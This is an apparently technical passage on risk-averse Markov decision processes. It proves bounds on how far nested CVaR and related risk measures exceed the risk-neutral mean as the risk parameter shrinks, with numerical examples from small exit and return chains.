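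When a solution exists, the algorithm estimates g by running value iteration for N steps and dividing the result by N. It then runs N anchored steps, each of which subtracts this estimate and averages the new values with those from the start of the anchored steps. For a large enough N, the resulting policy is optimal from every state. If the envelopes have finitely many corners, the error in g shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

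### How far CVaR is from the mean

Substitution compares theorems at R = E exactly. To see what happens for a small positive α, we can bound the difference between CVaR and the mean in a single step:

0 ≤ CVaR(v) − E[v] ≤ α·span(v).

By the dual representation, which Grand-Clément states with a compact envelope for finitely many outcomes, some distribution Q attains the CVaR. No outcome has more than 1/(1 − α) times its original probability under Q, so P − (1 − α)Q has no negative entries. Its entries sum to α, and dividing them by α gives another distribution Q′. Then P = (1 − α)Q + αQ′, and

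E_Q[v] − E[v] = α(E_Q[v] − E_Q′[v]) ≤ α·span(v).

The lower bound holds because the envelope contains P. The upper bound is an equality when every outcome in the worst 1 − α share has the largest value and every other outcome has the smallest.

### Discounted values as α shrinks

Let V be the risk-neutral value and V_R the nested CVaR value. Applying the one-step bound to each action gives V ≤ TV ≤ V + γα·span(V). Since T is a contraction with modulus γ,

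‖V_R − V‖ ≤ ‖TV_R − TV‖ + ‖TV − V‖ ≤ γ‖V_R − V‖ + γα·span(V),

and therefore

0 ≤ V_R(x) − V(x) ≤ γα·span(V)/(1 − γ) for every state x.

In the exit chain with p = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the bound is 0.9 × 0.05 × 5.26/0.1 = 2.37. The actual gap between the two values, 6.79 and 5.26, is 1.52 when computed before rounding.

The bound also limits how much risk aversion can increase expected cost. A policy that is optimal for nested CVaR has an expected cost of at most V_R, which exceeds the risk-neutral optimum by no more than the bound. A finite MDP has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so for small enough α every such policy that is optimal for nested CVaR is also optimal for the mean. For example, in a single choice between a certain cost of 3 and a cost of 5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, the means differ by 1 and the span is 5. The one-step bound therefore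 guarantees the risk-neutral choice for α below 0.2, although the choice doesn't change until α reaches 1/3.

### Average and total cost as α shrinks

For average cost, let (g, h) be any bounded solution of the risk-neutral optimality equation, and follow a policy π that attains its minimum. With γ = 1, the one-step bound gives

T_π h ≤ h + g + α·span(h),

where T_π is the risk-aware operator for π. Monotonicity and translation invariance let us apply this inequality n times, so the nested risk of n steps followed by a terminal cost h is at most h + n(g + α·span(h)). After division by n, the terminal cost vanishes in the limit. No policy has a nested CVaR below its expected cost, so from every starting state

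g ≤ optimal average risk ≤ g + α·span(h).

The risk-neutral policy π itself satisfies the upper bound, so a risk-averse policy can reduce the average risk by at most α·span(h).

The exit chain with p = 0.1 has g = 0 and h(1) = 10. At α = 0.1, the bound and the average risk from state 1 both equal 1. At α = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 but the average risk is 0. The gap narrows more gradually in the return chain, where state 0 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.2. That chain has g = 0.667 and span(h) = 3.33.

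| α | Exit chain, discounted: gap | Bound | Return chain, average: gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.05 | 1.52 | 2.37 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.474 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.047 | 0.0022 | 0.0033 |

The average-cost proof uses neither a Doeblin-type condition nor a contraction. The three-state chain without a common next state fails that condition at every α, but its average CVaR at level 0.05 is 0.208, close to the mean of 0.2 and well below the bound of 0.24.

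Convergence is not uniform across models, however. Wang and Atia give the example of a state that leads to an absorbing state with probability ε. Its long-run average equals that of the absorbing state for every positive ε, but jumps at ε = 0. CVaR at level α lowers an exit probability p to (p − α)/(1 − α), so it produces the same jump at α = p. For any fixed α, however small, an exit chain with p = α has an average risk of 1 instead of 0. This is consistent with the bound because span(h) = 1/p.

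For undiscounted total cost, the bound has one more factor, b(x), which is the longest expected time to the goal when both players try to delay arrival. If the model is uniformly risk-transient, the function u = V + α·span(V)·b satisfies Tu ≤ u, so V_R exceeds V by at most α·span(V)·b(x). In the exit chain at α = 0.05, the bound is 0.05 × 10 × 19 = 9.5, and the actual gap is 19 − 10 = 9. A finite transient MDP is uniformly risk-transient once α is below its smallest positive transition probability, so the total risk also tends to the expected total as α → 0.

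### Other risk measures

The discounted and average-cost proofs work for any monetary measure that is never below the mean. The total-cost proof also requires coherence, because it bounds the risk of a sum by the sum of the separate risks. It therefore does not cover the entropic measure. In each case, one replaces α·span(v) with a bound on how far the measure can exceed the mean in one step. In the table, S is the span of v.

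| Measure | Equals the expectation at | Excess over the mean is at most |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | α = 0 | αS |
| Mean-CVaR | η = 1 or α = 0 | (1 − η)αS |
| Mean-semideviation, exponent 1 | λ = 0 | λS/4 |
| Expectile, τ of at least 1/2 | τ = 1/2 | (2 − 1/τ)S |
| EVaR | α = 0 | S√(−½ log(1 − α)) |
| Entropic | the limit β → 0 | βS²/8 |

How close a small parameter brings a risk measure to the expectation depends on the measure. The excess of CVaR over the expectation shrinks in proportion to α, while that of EVaR can shrink only like √α. At level 0.01, the discounted value of the exit chain is 5.50 under CVaR and 6.48 under EVaR, compared with 5.26 under the expectation.

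For the entropic measure, the risk exceeds the mean by approximately β/2 times the variance. Shen and colleagues omit the factor of one half in their expansion. The earlier example cost of 0, 10 or 100 has a mean of 12 and a variance of 876, so at β = 0.001 the approximation gives 12.44, and the exact risk is 12.45. Murthy and colleagues state the corresponding limit for average cost, but their risk-sensitive average must first be divided by β, because otherwise it tends to zero as β does.

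Although the values converge to the risk-neutral values as α goes to 0, the linear equation for a fixed policy and the linear programme for the optimal value apply only when R is exactly the expectation, because the worst-case distribution depends on v at any positive α, however small.
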